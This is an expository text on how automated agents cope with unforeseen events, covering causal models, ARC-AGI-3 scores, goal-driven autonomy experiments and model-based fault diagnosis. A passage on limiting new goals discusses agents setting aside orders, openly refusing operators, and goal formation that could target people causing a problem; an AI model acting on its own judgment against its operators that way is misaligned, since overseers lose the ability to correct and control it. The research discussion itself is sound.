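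At Warsaw the crew found out within seconds that the brakes were not working, but they could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. They also wrongly believed that both main landing gears were on the runway. An astronaut wearing a faulty backpack could shut off one of its two control systems, but the real unit did not show which one had failed, so the astronaut had to pick at random.

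### Davis's answer and its limits

Davis wanted programs to have the kind of knowledge that the STS-2 engineers used, a *causal model* of how a device's parts work together and how one event causes another. With such a model, a program could work out a response when it had no suitable one to look up. He meant this to support existing methods, and still wanted engineers to plan responses wherever they could.

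The proposal supplies the reasons that rules leave out. A causal model of the tank would include how the volume changes, which is by inflow minus outflow. With half a litre a second coming in and 22 going out, a tank holding 9,400 litres loses 21.5 litres a second and will be empty in a little over seven minutes. The program could conclude that it needs the reserve pump without a rule about ice. It could also use the model to interpret "almost", since it could calculate that an inflow of half a litre a second is almost as bad as none and that 21 litres is almost as good as 22.

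At Warsaw, a program that reasoned about weight, lift and contact with the ground might have used the nose gear and the altitude reading as well as the shock absorbers. If it had detected the landing when the nose gear touched, the spoilers could have opened about 500 metres earlier. But such a program would also have more ways to detect a landing wrongly while the aircraft was still in the air, and nobody has shown that it would be safer overall.

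Davis conceded that no model can be complete. A model has to leave things out to be usable, but any omission may turn out to matter. On shuttle mission 41-C, the first attempt to attach a device to the Solar Max satellite failed because the satellite had undocumented extra hardware near the attachment point. An engineer who analysed a digital circuit with quantum mechanics would have too much detail to work with, while one who treated the signals as purely digital could miss a fault that appears only in the voltages.

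The tank example has the same problem. Its model describes water and pipes but not people, so a program that reasoned from it could still refill the tank while someone was cleaning it. A model can leave things out just as a list of rules can, but it usually misses fewer situations because one equation covers every combination of flows. However, the program now also has to notice when its model does not fit the situation.

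Davis treated that as an open research problem. One of his suggestions was to use several models with different assumptions, in the hope that their weaknesses would differ, though somebody would then have to decide what to do when the models gave conflicting results. His chapter is a research proposal and reports no trial of a program that works this way. Parts of medicine also lacked a causal theory good enough to build on, which is one reason rules of thumb were attractive.

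### Whether learned systems escape

A neural network learns from examples instead of following conditions that someone wrote one by one. It usually treats similar inputs alike, so it would probably give a patient aged 16 years and 11 months much the same diagnosis as one aged 17. This avoids many of the abrupt changes that cutoffs cause in a set of rules. But examples can omit a situation just as a rule's author can, and the learned fault detectors described earlier are less reliable in conditions that were rare in their training data. A system that keeps learning can adjust when somebody switches its rewards, but it has to fail for a while first.

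ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how AI systems cope with unfamiliar tasks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes 135 turn-based games that come without instructions or any hint about the goal, so players must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning before they can win. People with no preparation solved all 135 games.

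The score depends on how many actions the player needs. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

so an AI system that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1 per cent. The baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players, and beating it earns no bonus.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score from a leading model was 0.50 per cent, according to figures revised the following month. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7 per cent at a cost of $26,000 with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. With another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. A news report by EconoTimes (2026) still gave both figures in October.

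A score of 62.7 per cent reflects both how many levels the model completed and how many actions it took, so it is not the share of games solved. A system would score about the same if it completed every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline, or if it matched the baseline on five-eighths of equally weighted levels and failed the rest.

The harness affects older models' scores too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action. It scored 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect poor memory more than an inability to handle new situations.

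Even so, the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is good evidence that the brittleness argument does not apply unchanged here. The model can often discover the rules of these games without being given them. But hand-written help was extremely brittle. In tests with Duke University, a harness made for one known game brought Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1 per cent, but the model scored 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game.

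Fixed rules can nevertheless do well in unfamiliar games if they are general enough. A rule such as "try an action you have not tried here" applies in any game, unlike a rule about one game's doors and keys. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that does no learning but keeps track of the states it has reached and explores them systematically. On an early version of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than the language-model agents of the time.

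It is unclear how unfamiliar the games still are to newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July 2026, which ARC Prize credited to stronger reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on puzzles of the same type, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. One private benchmark is weak evidence, but a brittle learned system would be expected to do much worse on problems only slightly different from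 familiar ones.

High scores make it more plausible that a system could work out a response to an unforeseen event in real use once it knew that its usual response did not apply, but they are little evidence of whether it would notice this. An ARC-AGI-3 player can see from the start that it has no instructions, whereas the agents in Kraishan's trials met a wrong value in the middle of routine work and often accepted it. Each game also has a solution that untrained people have found, which is not true of every fault. A wrong move in a game only lowers the player's efficiency, so experimenting is a sensible way to learn, but the crew at Warsaw had 31 seconds between first touching the runway and reaching its end, and could not try again.

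## When the goal no longer fits the situation

An agent can carry out every action correctly and still do something pointless if its goal no longer makes sense. If the delivery van reaches a closed bridge, its plan has failed, but the parcel still has to get to the house, so the van should look for another route. If instead the bridge is open but the customer moved to another town yesterday, every action in the plan will work, and the van will leave the parcel inside the gate of an empty house and report success.

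Planning researchers write a planning problem as (Σ, s, g), where Σ describes the possible states and actions, s is the current state and g is the goal. A program that *replans* after a failure finds a new list of actions from the new s to the same g. This is the right response to the closed bridge, but it doesn't help with the empty house, because the program doesn't check whether g is still worth reaching.

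Anderson and Perlis's lost satellite, like the van at the empty house, needed a new goal. Once it had turned away from Earth as ordered, it needed the goal of facing Earth again, and nobody could send it one. The expectation of regular contact that they suggested would have revealed the problem but would not have been enough by itself. A program that could only replan could not have responded, because its plan was already complete. The satellite's goal was inadequate from the start, whereas the van's became inadequate when the situation changed.

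### Goal-driven autonomy

*Goal-driven autonomy* is a design for agents that can change their goals while they act. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, trace the name to a 2010 paper on a naval strategy simulation and describe a cycle of four steps:

1. **Discrepancy detection.** The agent compares what it observes with what it expected.
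2. **Explanation.** It looks for a cause that would account for the mismatch.
3. **Goal formulation.** It may create one or more new goals in response to that cause.
4. **Goal selection.** It chooses which goals to pursue next. The others can wait on a list, the *goal agenda*.

A planner then produces a plan for the chosen goal, with new expectations, and the next discrepancy starts the cycle again. The agent may also keep its current goal and only replan.

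Agents select goals in different ways. Dannenhauer and colleagues mention one system that gives each goal a priority from zero to ten and another that compares a goal's expected benefit with its expected cost. Their own program picks the goal it is closest to achieving, which was enough for their study of expectations.

### A convoy meets an unknown ship

In an example that Dannenhauer and colleagues adapt from the 2010 paper, a naval convoy is delivering equipment when one of its escorts detects a vessel it can't identify. Suppose the agent in command expected open water, its goal is "equipment at the port", and the unknown ship is four miles off the route.

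A replanner would check whether the rest of its plan could still work. The ship is not in the way, so the convoy would sail on. If the ship lay across the route, the replanner would plot a course around it. Either response is fine if the ship is a trawler, but could be disastrous if it is a warship waiting for the convoy. The goal, however, refers only to the equipment and the port.

A goal-driven agent would treat the ship as a discrepancy and try to explain it, but it would have too little information to tell whether the ship was a trawler or a warship. Dannenhauer and colleagues give two goals it might consider: to abort the mission and return to the port of departure, or to hold the convoy and send escorts to identify the ship. If it chose to identify the ship, it would keep the delivery as a pending goal. The convoy could resume its journey if the escorts reported a trawler, but would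 have a reason to turn back if they reported a warship.

The agent's response depends heavily on how it selects its goals. If it always picked the goal it was closest to achieving, a convoy half an hour from its destination might sail past the unknown ship, just as the replanner would.

### Explaining the mismatch

In May 2005, NASA's rover Opportunity was crossing a dune on Mars when its operators noticed it was moving less than expected. They couldn't fully observe the ground around it, but they inferred that it was stuck in loose soil and planned its escape accordingly. Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk (2012) use this case in *DISCOVERHISTORY* to introduce an algorithm that makes similar inferences.

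DiscoverHistory keeps a record of the agent's actions and observations, along with the events assumed to have happened between them. When a new observation contradicts the record, the algorithm can add an event that the agent did not see, remove an assumed event, or assume that some hidden fact was true from the start. A change may cause further contradictions, so the search continues until the record is consistent. The algorithm gives priority to the record that needs the fewest changes.

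Suppose a rover tries to drive east but stays where it is. The algorithm removes the move from the record of events and must then explain why it did not happen. A rover can move only if there is no pit at its location, so one possible explanation is that it has been in a hidden pit all along. The rover can now plan to dig itself out. Without that explanation, it might try to drive east again.

Molineaux and colleagues compared an agent that used the algorithm with a copy that could replan but not explain. They generated 25 random problems in each of two simulated domains:

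- **Rovers.** Three rovers each had to reach a destination on a six-by-six grid with hidden sand, pits and winds that could confuse a compass. The agent without explanations achieved 65.3 per cent of the goals, or 49 of 75. With explanations, it achieved 78.7 per cent, or 59.
- **Satellites.** Three satellites had to take eight images between them despite fuel leaks, motor faults and exploding stars that could damage their instruments. The success rate rose from 52.5 to 76.0 per cent, or from 105 to 152 of 200 goals.

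Both differences were statistically significant. Without the hidden obstacles, both agents achieved every goal in the rover problems. When each kind of obstacle had a 30 per cent chance of occurring at each location, the agent with explanations achieved its goals 50 per cent more often than the other agent.

If the algorithm finds no consistent explanation, it discards the record and starts again from the latest observation. The researchers designed the domains around hidden causes that the algorithm's model could represent, so the domains suited it. The tasks also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment supports the explanation step of goal-driven autonomy but does not test whether an agent should change its goals.

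### Why not every discrepancy is a problem

An agent that reacted to every discrepancy might never finish its original task. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, give the example of somebody whose roommate unexpectedly plays loud music. Whether this discrepancy is a problem depends on her goal. The music is a problem if she is studying for an exam but not if she is doing her laundry.

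They define a *problem* as a discrepancy that meets a further set of conditions. In slightly simplified notation, a discrepancy d is a problem for an agent with goal agenda G if

s_c ⊨ d, s_e ⊭ d, restricts(g, d), g ∈ G, ω → d, ω ∉ G

The first two conditions require that d is true in the current state, s_c, and that the agent did not expect it, given the expected state, s_e. The next two require that d restricts some goal g on the agenda, meaning no plan can achieve g without first eliminating d. The last two require an explanation that traces d to a root cause ω, which must not be one of the agent's own goals. If the student had set out to get her roommate to practise the drums, the noise would not count as a problem.

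Taken literally, the definition is narrower than the example suggests. A student with earplugs or a nearby library can study without stopping the music, so the music would not be a problem, even though it forces her to change her plans. The unknown ship might not be a problem either, because if it is harmless, the convoy can reach the port without dealing with it. The definition covers obstacles well but leaves out risks and inconveniences.

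### Mines in a shipping lane

Kondrakunta and colleagues tested the distinction with a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour. Ships cross the harbour along a single lane. The vehicle expects mines in two areas of the lane, and its goals are to clear both and return home. A mine anywhere else is a discrepancy, but the researchers count it as a problem only if it is in the lane, where it could sink a ship.

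On its way to the first area, the vehicle finds a mine outside the lane. This matches none of its stored explanations, so it carries on. Between the two areas, it finds another mine, inside the lane. This situation matches a stored explanation, so the vehicle adds the removal of that mine to its agenda.

The researchers compared three agents. The *baseline* agent ignored all unexpected mines, the *eager* agent cleared every mine it met, and the goal-driven agent cleared only the unexpected mines in the lane. Six ships set off between 0 and 2 seconds of simulated time after the vehicle. The researchers varied the density of mines and averaged the results over ten runs of each scenario.

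When the ships left at the same time as the vehicle, few got through, whichever agent was in control. When they left half a second later, the goal-driven agent had already cleared the first area and some of the other mines in the lane, while the eager agent had spent part of its time on mines that threatened nobody. The average difference between these two agents was small because they did almost equally well when mines were sparse, but at medium and high densities the difference was two ships out of six. Delays beyond 1.5 seconds made no further difference because each agent had done all it was going to do by then.

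The vehicle responded correctly because the researchers had written an explanation that applied only to mines inside the lane. It did not apply the formal definition directly. None of its three goals was about ships, and a mine between the two areas would not obviously prevent it from clearing them and going home. The mine threatened a goal of the people who sent the vehicle.

Their second experiment shows this dependence on the designer more clearly. An agent runs an institution with a budget of $4,000 and tries to raise its reputation by introducing policies at $25 each. An uncontested policy adds 5 points. Employees sometimes object, with an intensity between 1 and 100, and the agent can pay to settle the dispute or ignore it. The eager agent settled every dispute and was slightly ahead between about 50 and 120 policies, but it ran out of money at 140 and its reputation began to fall.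 The goal-driven agent settled only disputes of intensity 35 or more, and its reputation kept rising until about 150. The baseline agent settled none, and its reputation was negative after 50.

The scoring formula also changes at 35. Ignoring a dispute of intensity 34 lowers the score by 0.34 points, ignoring one of 35 lowers it by 0.70, and ignoring one of 100 lowers it by 15. So the researchers gave the goal-driven agent the same threshold at which the penalty for ignoring disputes increases. The experiment shows that ignoring small problems helps when money is limited, but not that an agent can work out on its own which problems are small.

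### Catching the arsonist

When a fire breaks out on a building site, the goal should be to put it out. After several fires, it may be better to find out who is starting them. Paisner, Cox and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems* using MIDCA, a program with two cycles. The first cycle perceives, plans and acts, and the second is intended to monitor the program's own reasoning. The experiment concerned goals in the first cycle.

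MIDCA built simple towers from rectangular blocks, each with a triangular block as a roof. At each of 1,000 time steps, a hidden arsonist had a 40 per cent chance of setting a block on fire unless MIDCA had already caught him. A completed tower earned one point for every block that was not burning. The researchers tried three versions:

| Version | Response to fires | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals | Ignores them | about 238 |
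| Statistical goals | Puts them out | 367 |
| Statistical goals with explanation | Catches the arsonist | 584 |

The version with fixed goals completed the most towers, but most were burning. The second version had learned from only four examples to form a goal of putting out a fire. It spent so much time putting out fires that it built fewer towers. The third version used a stored explanation in which an arsonist lights a block, and it formed the goal of apprehending him early in the run. After that there were no new fires, and it built nearly as many towers as the first version.

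Paisner and colleagues describe the highest score as 245.4 per cent better than the baseline. In fact 584 is about 245 per cent *of* the baseline score, which makes it about 145 per cent better. (The baseline score in the table follows from their statement that 367 was 54.2 per cent better.)

The result shows how much an agent can gain by removing a cause instead of repeatedly treating its effects. But the researchers put an arsonist in the simulation and also gave MIDCA the explanation that an arsonist was setting the fires. If faulty wiring had caused them, MIDCA could have relied on the same explanation and pursued an arsonist who did not exist. Paisner and colleagues say the example is too simple to generalise from easily.

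### Whether this is only replanning for a higher goal

A critic could say that none of these agents changed its goal. The convoy's commanders always wanted to deliver the equipment without losing the ships, and holding the convoy was a better plan for doing so.

Some invented figures make the criticism more concrete. Let a delivery be worth 100, the loss of the convoy −500, and the delay while escorts identify the ship −5. Suppose the unknown ship is hostile with probability p, and that a hostile ship will destroy a convoy that sails on but can't harm one that stops to identify it. The expected values are:

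- sail on: 100(1 − p) − 500p
- identify the ship, then deliver if it is harmless: 100(1 − p) − 5
- turn back: 0

Identifying the ship is better than sailing on if p is above 1 per cent, and turning back is best if p is above 95 per cent. An ordinary planner with this scale of values could choose correctly among all three options without changing its goal.

The formal notation also supports the critic. Kondrakunta and colleagues represent goal change as a function β(s, g), which takes the current state and goal and returns a goal. An agent is an ordinary planner if β always returns the goal it received. Otherwise the agent can change its goal, but by a rule that stays the same. Some agents learn part of this rule, but they need a standard to learn from, such as a game's score.

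The experiments also fit this account. In each, the measure of success never changed, whether it was ships crossing the harbour, the institution's reputation or blocks that were not burning. None of them included a planner that had the full measure as its goal from the start. A vehicle ordered to clear every mine it found in the lane might have done as well as the goal-driven one. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra knowledge the researchers gave the goal-driven agents.

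Goal-driven autonomy can still be useful even though, as the critic points out, these agents serve fixed purposes. People usually give orders such as "deliver the equipment", which leave most of the purpose unstated. Stating the whole purpose would mean putting a value on every outcome and estimating probabilities such as p, and nobody has done this for an unanticipated event. An agent that can set aside an order when the order no longer serves its purpose therefore has an advantage over one that can't.

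So a fixed goal causes failures in unforeseen situations when it is only a proxy for what people want, much as compressed shock absorbers were a proxy for being on the ground at Warsaw. A goal-driven agent can have the same problem in its goals rather than its rules if its designers have misunderstood the purpose.

### Keeping new goals close to what operators want

An agent that can set aside an order may do so when it shouldn't. The convoy might turn back because of a trawler while troops at the port are waiting for the equipment. Kondrakunta and colleagues acknowledge that there is no recognised general definition of a correct goal agenda, so nobody can test an agent's new goals against one.

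Their own method shows why some limit is necessary. To form a goal, the agent works back through the explanation and considers eliminating the people or objects that caused the problem. This is reasonable when the cause is a mine, but not when it is the student's roommate. In the institution, where employees cause the disputes, the goal is to negotiate with them. The designers chose that goal, but their definition of a problem would also have allowed something more drastic.

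The strictest limit is to let the agent form only goals its designers have provided for. MIDCA's designers decided in advance that goals about fires would come before goals about construction, and they wrote the explanation that led MIDCA to the arsonist. This limit makes the agent easier to predict, but its list of explanations can be incomplete, just as a list of rules can.

Researchers on goal reasoning have proposed several looser limits. Under one, the agent suggests a new goal and waits for an operator to approve it. This works for a robot in contact with people, but an underwater vehicle may have to surface to ask, and the satellite could not ask at all.

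Another proposal lets the agent choose among goals but restricts how it pursues them. In one design for teams of unmanned vehicles, software generates each vehicle's controller from formal rules about where the vehicle may carry out each behaviour and what it must do if, for example, it runs low on fuel. The controller is guaranteed to follow these rules, but not to handle dangers they omit.

A softer limit changes how the agent weighs its goals. In a simulation of Mars rovers, researchers gave the agent a motive to pursue its operators' goals, and this motive grew stronger the longer the agent went without achieving any of them. Such an agent is less likely to neglect its operators' goals for long, though it may still put something else first for a while.

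Some researchers would instead let an agent openly refuse an order, for instance when its sensors detect something the operator doesn't know about. The agent would explain its objection and recommend another goal. The operator could then correct a mistaken objection, but only if there was time to discuss it.

The satellite would have needed only enough freedom to turn back towards Earth after a day without contact. Its operators could then have decided what it should do next. But somebody would have had to think of allowing this before giving the original command to turn.

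## Finding the damage and its cause

An agent that changes its goal after a mismatch needs the right explanation for the mismatch. MIDCA ended the fires by catching an arsonist, which worked because an arsonist really was setting them. The search for such an explanation is called *diagnosis*. It includes *damage assessment*, to work out what the system can no longer rely on, and *causal diagnosis*, to work out what caused the damage.

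A driver whose fuel gauge sticks at "full" should stop trusting it at once, but a mechanic has to know whether the cause is a bad float or a loose wire to repair it. Similarly, the flight controllers on STS-2 didn't need to know the cause of the fault to respond to it, but the engineers who redesigned the pump did.

### Four explanations for one reading

Suppose the delivery van's program orders a drive of 40 metres, but satellite positioning indicates the van has moved only 36. The cause could be in the van's surroundings, a sensor, an actuator such as the motor, or the program's model of the van.

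Two other measurements would help. The van's wheel counter multiplies the number of turns by the tyre circumference stored in the program, and somebody could get out and use a tape measure.

| Source of the discrepancy | Satellite | Wheel counter | Tape measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World: the wheels slip in mud | 36 | 40 | 36 |
| Sensor: the satellite receiver is wrong | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| Actuator: the motor turns the wheels too little | 36 | 36 | 36 |
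| Model: the tyres are smaller than the program assumes | 36 | 40 | 36 |

The satellite reading is the same in every row, so it can't separate the four causes. The wheel counter identifies the motor as the cause, and the tape measure identifies the receiver, but mud and small tyres still give identical readings. A second drive on dry tarmac would tell them apart, because the gap would disappear if mud had caused it and remain if the tyres had.

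In the last row, the cause is the program's wrong figure for the tyres. Nothing on the van is broken, so a mechanic who looked only for broken parts would never find it. De Kleer and Williams point out in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987) that an engineer repairing a device normally assumes that the model is right and the device wrong, while a scientist testing a theory assumes the opposite. Both can use the same reasoning, but somebody has to decide which assumptions are open to doubt.

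### Conflict sets and hitting sets

De Kleer and Williams built a program called the General Diagnostic Engine, which finds faulty parts by reasoning from how a device should work. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a logical theory of the same method in the same year. It is now known as *consistency-based diagnosis*, and it starts from three things:

- a *system description*, which gives the behaviour of each working component and how the components connect
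- a list of the *components* that could be faulty
- the *observations*

The program first assumes that every component works. If that assumption contradicts the observations, at least one component must be faulty, and the program searches for the smallest sets of components whose failure would resolve the contradiction. The later paper *Local Diagnosis* restates Reiter's definitions. A *conflict set* is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the description and the observations. A *hitting set* contains at least one member of every conflict set. A *diagnosis* is a minimal hitting set, one that stops being a hitting set if any member is removed.

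In symbols, let SD be the system description, OBS the observations and ok(c) the statement that component c works. A set C is a conflict set if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {ok(c) : c ∈ C}

is contradictory. A diagnosis is a smallest set of components whose removal from the list of working parts makes the contradiction disappear.

### Three multipliers and two adders

The standard example is a small circuit that does arithmetic:

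- M1 multiplies 3 by 2 and sends the result, X, to A1.
- M2 multiplies 2 by 3 and sends the result, Y, to both A1 and A2.
- M3 multiplies 2 by 3 and sends the result, Z, to A2.
- A1 adds X and Y to give the output F.
- A2 adds Y and Z to give the output G.

Each product should be 6, so both outputs should be 12. Somebody measures them and finds that F is 10 and G is 12.

The prediction that F is 12 depends on M1, M2 and A1. Since F is 10, those three cannot all be working, and {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict set.

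The second conflict set is less obvious because it comes from G, which helps locate the fault even though it has its expected value. Suppose A1 and M1 work. M1 then gives X = 6, and since F is 10, Y must be 4. If M3 and A2 work too, Z is 6 and G should be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is also a conflict set.

To find the diagnoses, the program takes the conflict sets one at a time. The first can be explained by blaming A1, M1 or M2 alone. A1 and M1 also belong to the second conflict set, so they need no help. M2 does not, so the program tries adding each member of the second set to it. Adding A1 or M1 would be pointless, because either is enough alone. That leaves four minimal diagnoses:

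- {A1}: the adder gives 10 instead of 12.
- {M1}: the multiplier gives 4 instead of 6.
- {A2, M2}: M2 gives 4, and A2 happens to add 2 too many.
- {M2, M3}: M2 gives 4, and M3 happens to give 8.

M2 cannot be the only faulty part because its wrong result would have affected both outputs. A program limited to single faults could just take A1 and M1, the components in both conflict sets, but it would miss the two pairs.

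Any larger set that contains one of these four is also possible. The two readings rule out only five of the 32 combinations of working and faulty components, so the program lists the minimal diagnoses instead of all 27 that remain. This matters more for larger devices, since 100 components have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. De Kleer and Williams say the work typically grows with the square or cube of the number of possible faults, but grows exponentially in the worst case.

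The example assumes both readings are correct. If the designer lists the meters at F and G as two more components, the F meter joins both conflict sets and the G meter joins the second. There are then six minimal diagnoses, including the F meter alone and M2 together with the G meter. A program with such a list could not have dismissed the high pH reading on STS-2 without considering that the meter might be right.

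### Choosing the next measurement

To choose between the diagnoses, the program needs the failure rate of each component. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, independently of the others. A particular pair of faults is 99 times less likely than one of them alone. After the two readings, the probability is 47.8 per cent that only A1 is faulty, 47.8 per cent that only M1 is, and about 0.5 per cent that A2 and M2 both are.

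The next measurement should distinguish between the most likely diagnoses. If A1 is faulty, X is 6, and if M1 is faulty, X is 4. Y and Z would be 6 in both cases, so the engineer would probably learn very little from measuring them.

De Kleer and Williams express this using *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each diagnosis. H is zero when one diagnosis is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The best measurement is the one that leaves the lowest expected entropy. They turn this into a score for which 1 means that a measurement is useless and lower is better. With two equally likely readings, the score is 1 + ln 0.5, or about 0.31. X scores 0.28 because the program also allows for unlikely combinations of faults under which X could have any value. Y scores 0.94 and Z scores 0.97.

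They then trace how the program handles an awkward case with two faults. M2 gives a result 2 too low and A2 gives one 2 too high, so the errors cancel at G. The table shows how the probabilities change. The figures for the pair after the first, second and fourth readings follow from the same assumptions.

| Latest reading | A1 alone | M1 alone | A2 and M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 10 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
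| G = 12 | 47.8% | 47.8% | 0.5% |
| X = 6 | 94.2% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Y = 4 | 0 | 0 | 49% |
| Z = 6 | 0 | 0 | 97.0% |

The program reaches the correct diagnosis only because it keeps measuring. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when one explanation reaches a probability such as 90 per cent, with a higher limit if mistakes have serious consequences. With a limit of 90 per cent, the program would have stopped after the third reading and recommended replacing A1, which was working.

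The assumption that faults are independent contributes to this. If there were also one chance in a thousand that a power surge had damaged both A2 and M2, A1's probability after the third reading would be about 86 per cent instead of 94. That is below the limit, so the program would have gone on to measure Y and found that a fault in A1 alone could not explain the readings. De Kleer and Williams say their approach could be extended to dependent faults, but that this would take a lot of data.

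### Faults missing from the catalogue

The program's model specified that M2 should multiply 2 by 3, so a result of 4 was wrong even if nobody had seen a multiplier do that before. The program did not need a description of how M2 might fail. This is the main advantage of consistency-based diagnosis over a catalogue that links known faults to their symptoms.

A fault catalogue can work well until a fault occurs that it does not list. Stanley (2010), in *Model Completeness Assumptions*, calls this a *novel fault*. He observes that a system usually still detects it, because detection depends on a model of normal operation, but then chooses the wrong cause, since the right one is not in the catalogue.

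This can happen with the factory's water tank. Its fault signature matrix lists flow meter A as faulty when flow meter B and the gauge agree with each other but not with meter A. If the pipe cracks between the two meters, meter A might correctly show 22 litres a second while meter B and the gauge both show 20. This pattern matches the signature of a faulty meter A, so anyone following the matrix would replace a working meter.

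Stanley sensibly recommends a warning when the symptoms are not close to any known pattern, but there would be no warning here because the match is perfect. He adds that mistakes can be harder to detect with methods that allow several faults at once, since some combination of known faults may fit the symptoms exactly and still be wrong.

A consistency-based program would list the pipe as a component that should deliver as much water as it receives. The mismatch between the meters gives the conflict set {meter A, pipe, meter B}, and the mismatch between meter A and the gauge gives {meter A, pipe, gauge, tank}. Meter A and the pipe belong to both sets, so each is a diagnosis by itself. The program still can't determine which is faulty, but it has identified the pipe as a possible cause without any information about cracks.

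Without a catalogue of faults, the program can flag a component that couldn't have caused the symptoms. If meter B showed more water than meter A, the program would still flag the pipe, even though a cracked pipe can't create water. De Kleer and Williams describe an earlier program, SOPHIE, that listed the ways each component could fail. If none of a component's listed faults could explain the symptoms, SOPHIE treated the component as working. This can considerably reduce the number of components to check, but it is safe only if the list of faults is complete.

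Consistency-based diagnosis is also more useful for damage assessment than for causal diagnosis. It can show that the pipe is leaking, but not whether frost, corrosion or careless digging cracked it.

### Faults in the connections

The pipe was among the possible causes only because the designer had listed it. A fault that changes how the parts connect can cause much worse errors in the program's diagnosis.

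In binary, 6 is 110. Suppose all five components of the arithmetic circuit work, but a splash of solder joins the wires that carry the last two digits of X. Suppose also that a 0 overrides a 1 when two wires touch. A1 then receives 100, which is 4. F is 10 and G is 12, as before.

The program sensibly recommends measuring X, and the result is 4. According to its description, only M1 affects X, so every remaining diagnosis includes M1 and the program concludes that M1 must be faulty. But when somebody replaces M1, F is still 10.

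De Kleer and Williams allow a designer to list "there is no short circuit here" as an assumption that can fail, just like "M1 works". But a short circuit can occur in many places. If each of the circuit's ten quantities uses four wires, there are 40 wires and 780 pairs that might touch. Davis suggested considering the most likely categories of fault first and moving on to others only if these fail to explain the symptoms. Here, though, a faulty M1 explains the symptoms completely, so the program would not consider a short circuit until replacing M1 had failed to help.

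Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, thought the basic method could now handle broken components in simple devices that don't change over time. They still saw problems with complicated or changing devices, and with components that fail in ways that aren't among a program's hypotheses.

The General Diagnostic Engine assumes that a quantity stays the same once measured, which is a serious restriction. If M1 failed only when it was warm, the engineer might measure X while M1 was cool and get 6, and the program would then discard M1 as the sole explanation. In *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults*, Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu extend the method to faults that come and go, and to faults in which several components affect the same object. Their extension is meant for machines such as printers and production lines, where a sheet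 of paper or a part passes through many components in turn.

### A robot that revised its model of its own body

If a device's structure can change, one option is to infer that structure. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson did this with a four-legged robot, which they described in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). The robot had eight motorised joints and no fixed description of how its body was put together. It moved, recorded its sensor readings, and searched for models of a body that would have produced them.

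Several models usually fitted the readings so far, so the robot looked for a movement for which they predicted very different readings, and made that movement next. This is much like measuring X to separate A1 from M1, except that the robot had to act to get its measurement. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the old models no longer predicted the readings correctly. The robot revised them and used the result to work out another way to walk.

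The robot could assess damage, inferring that a leg had become shorter without needing to know how. But its candidate explanations described only its body, so it would presumably have attributed the effects of an unexpectedly slippery floor to some change in its shape.

### A robot that tests its explanations

A more recent robot is designed to distinguish causes as well. In *Self-Debugging Robots* (2024), Thierauf and Scheutz used a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, a depth camera in its head and a laser scanner in its base. They gave the robot a graph with 34 nodes. Eight are checks, such as "the robot is making progress towards its destination". Sixteen are parts and processes that the checks depend on, and ten are possible problems, such as a broken arm or an obstructed camera.

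In the first demonstration, something covers the camera. The robot detects obstacles wherever it turns and can't find a way through. Its wheels and motion sensor show that it is moving as commanded, but the check on progress fails. Several problems in the graph could account for this, so the robot looks for actions that would separate them:

1. It holds its gripper in front of the camera and looks for a marker on it. It can't see the marker, so either the camera or the arm has a problem.
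2. It moves the gripper in front of the laser scanner. The scanner registers the gripper, so the arm works.
3. It has no test that can distinguish a broken camera from an obstructed one, so it tries a remedy for the second. It sweeps its arm across its face, the obstruction goes, and the robot completes its journey.

When several tests are available, the robot prefers one that is relevant to about half of the remaining problems. This is a simpler version of the entropy calculation that treats all the problems as equally likely.

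In the second demonstration, Thierauf and Scheutz covered the laser scanner to simulate damage. The robot swept its arm in front of the scanner, and when this didn't help, it concluded that the scanner was broken. This was technically the wrong cause, because the scanner worked but was still covered. The damage assessment was right, though, and the robot stopped using the scanner, drove more slowly and reached its destination.

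The third demonstration combined a blocked head sensor with a wheel that turned too slowly, and the robot compensated for both. In the fourth, an emergency stop cut power to the motors. Every test that involved movement failed, so the robot could not find the cause and called for help.

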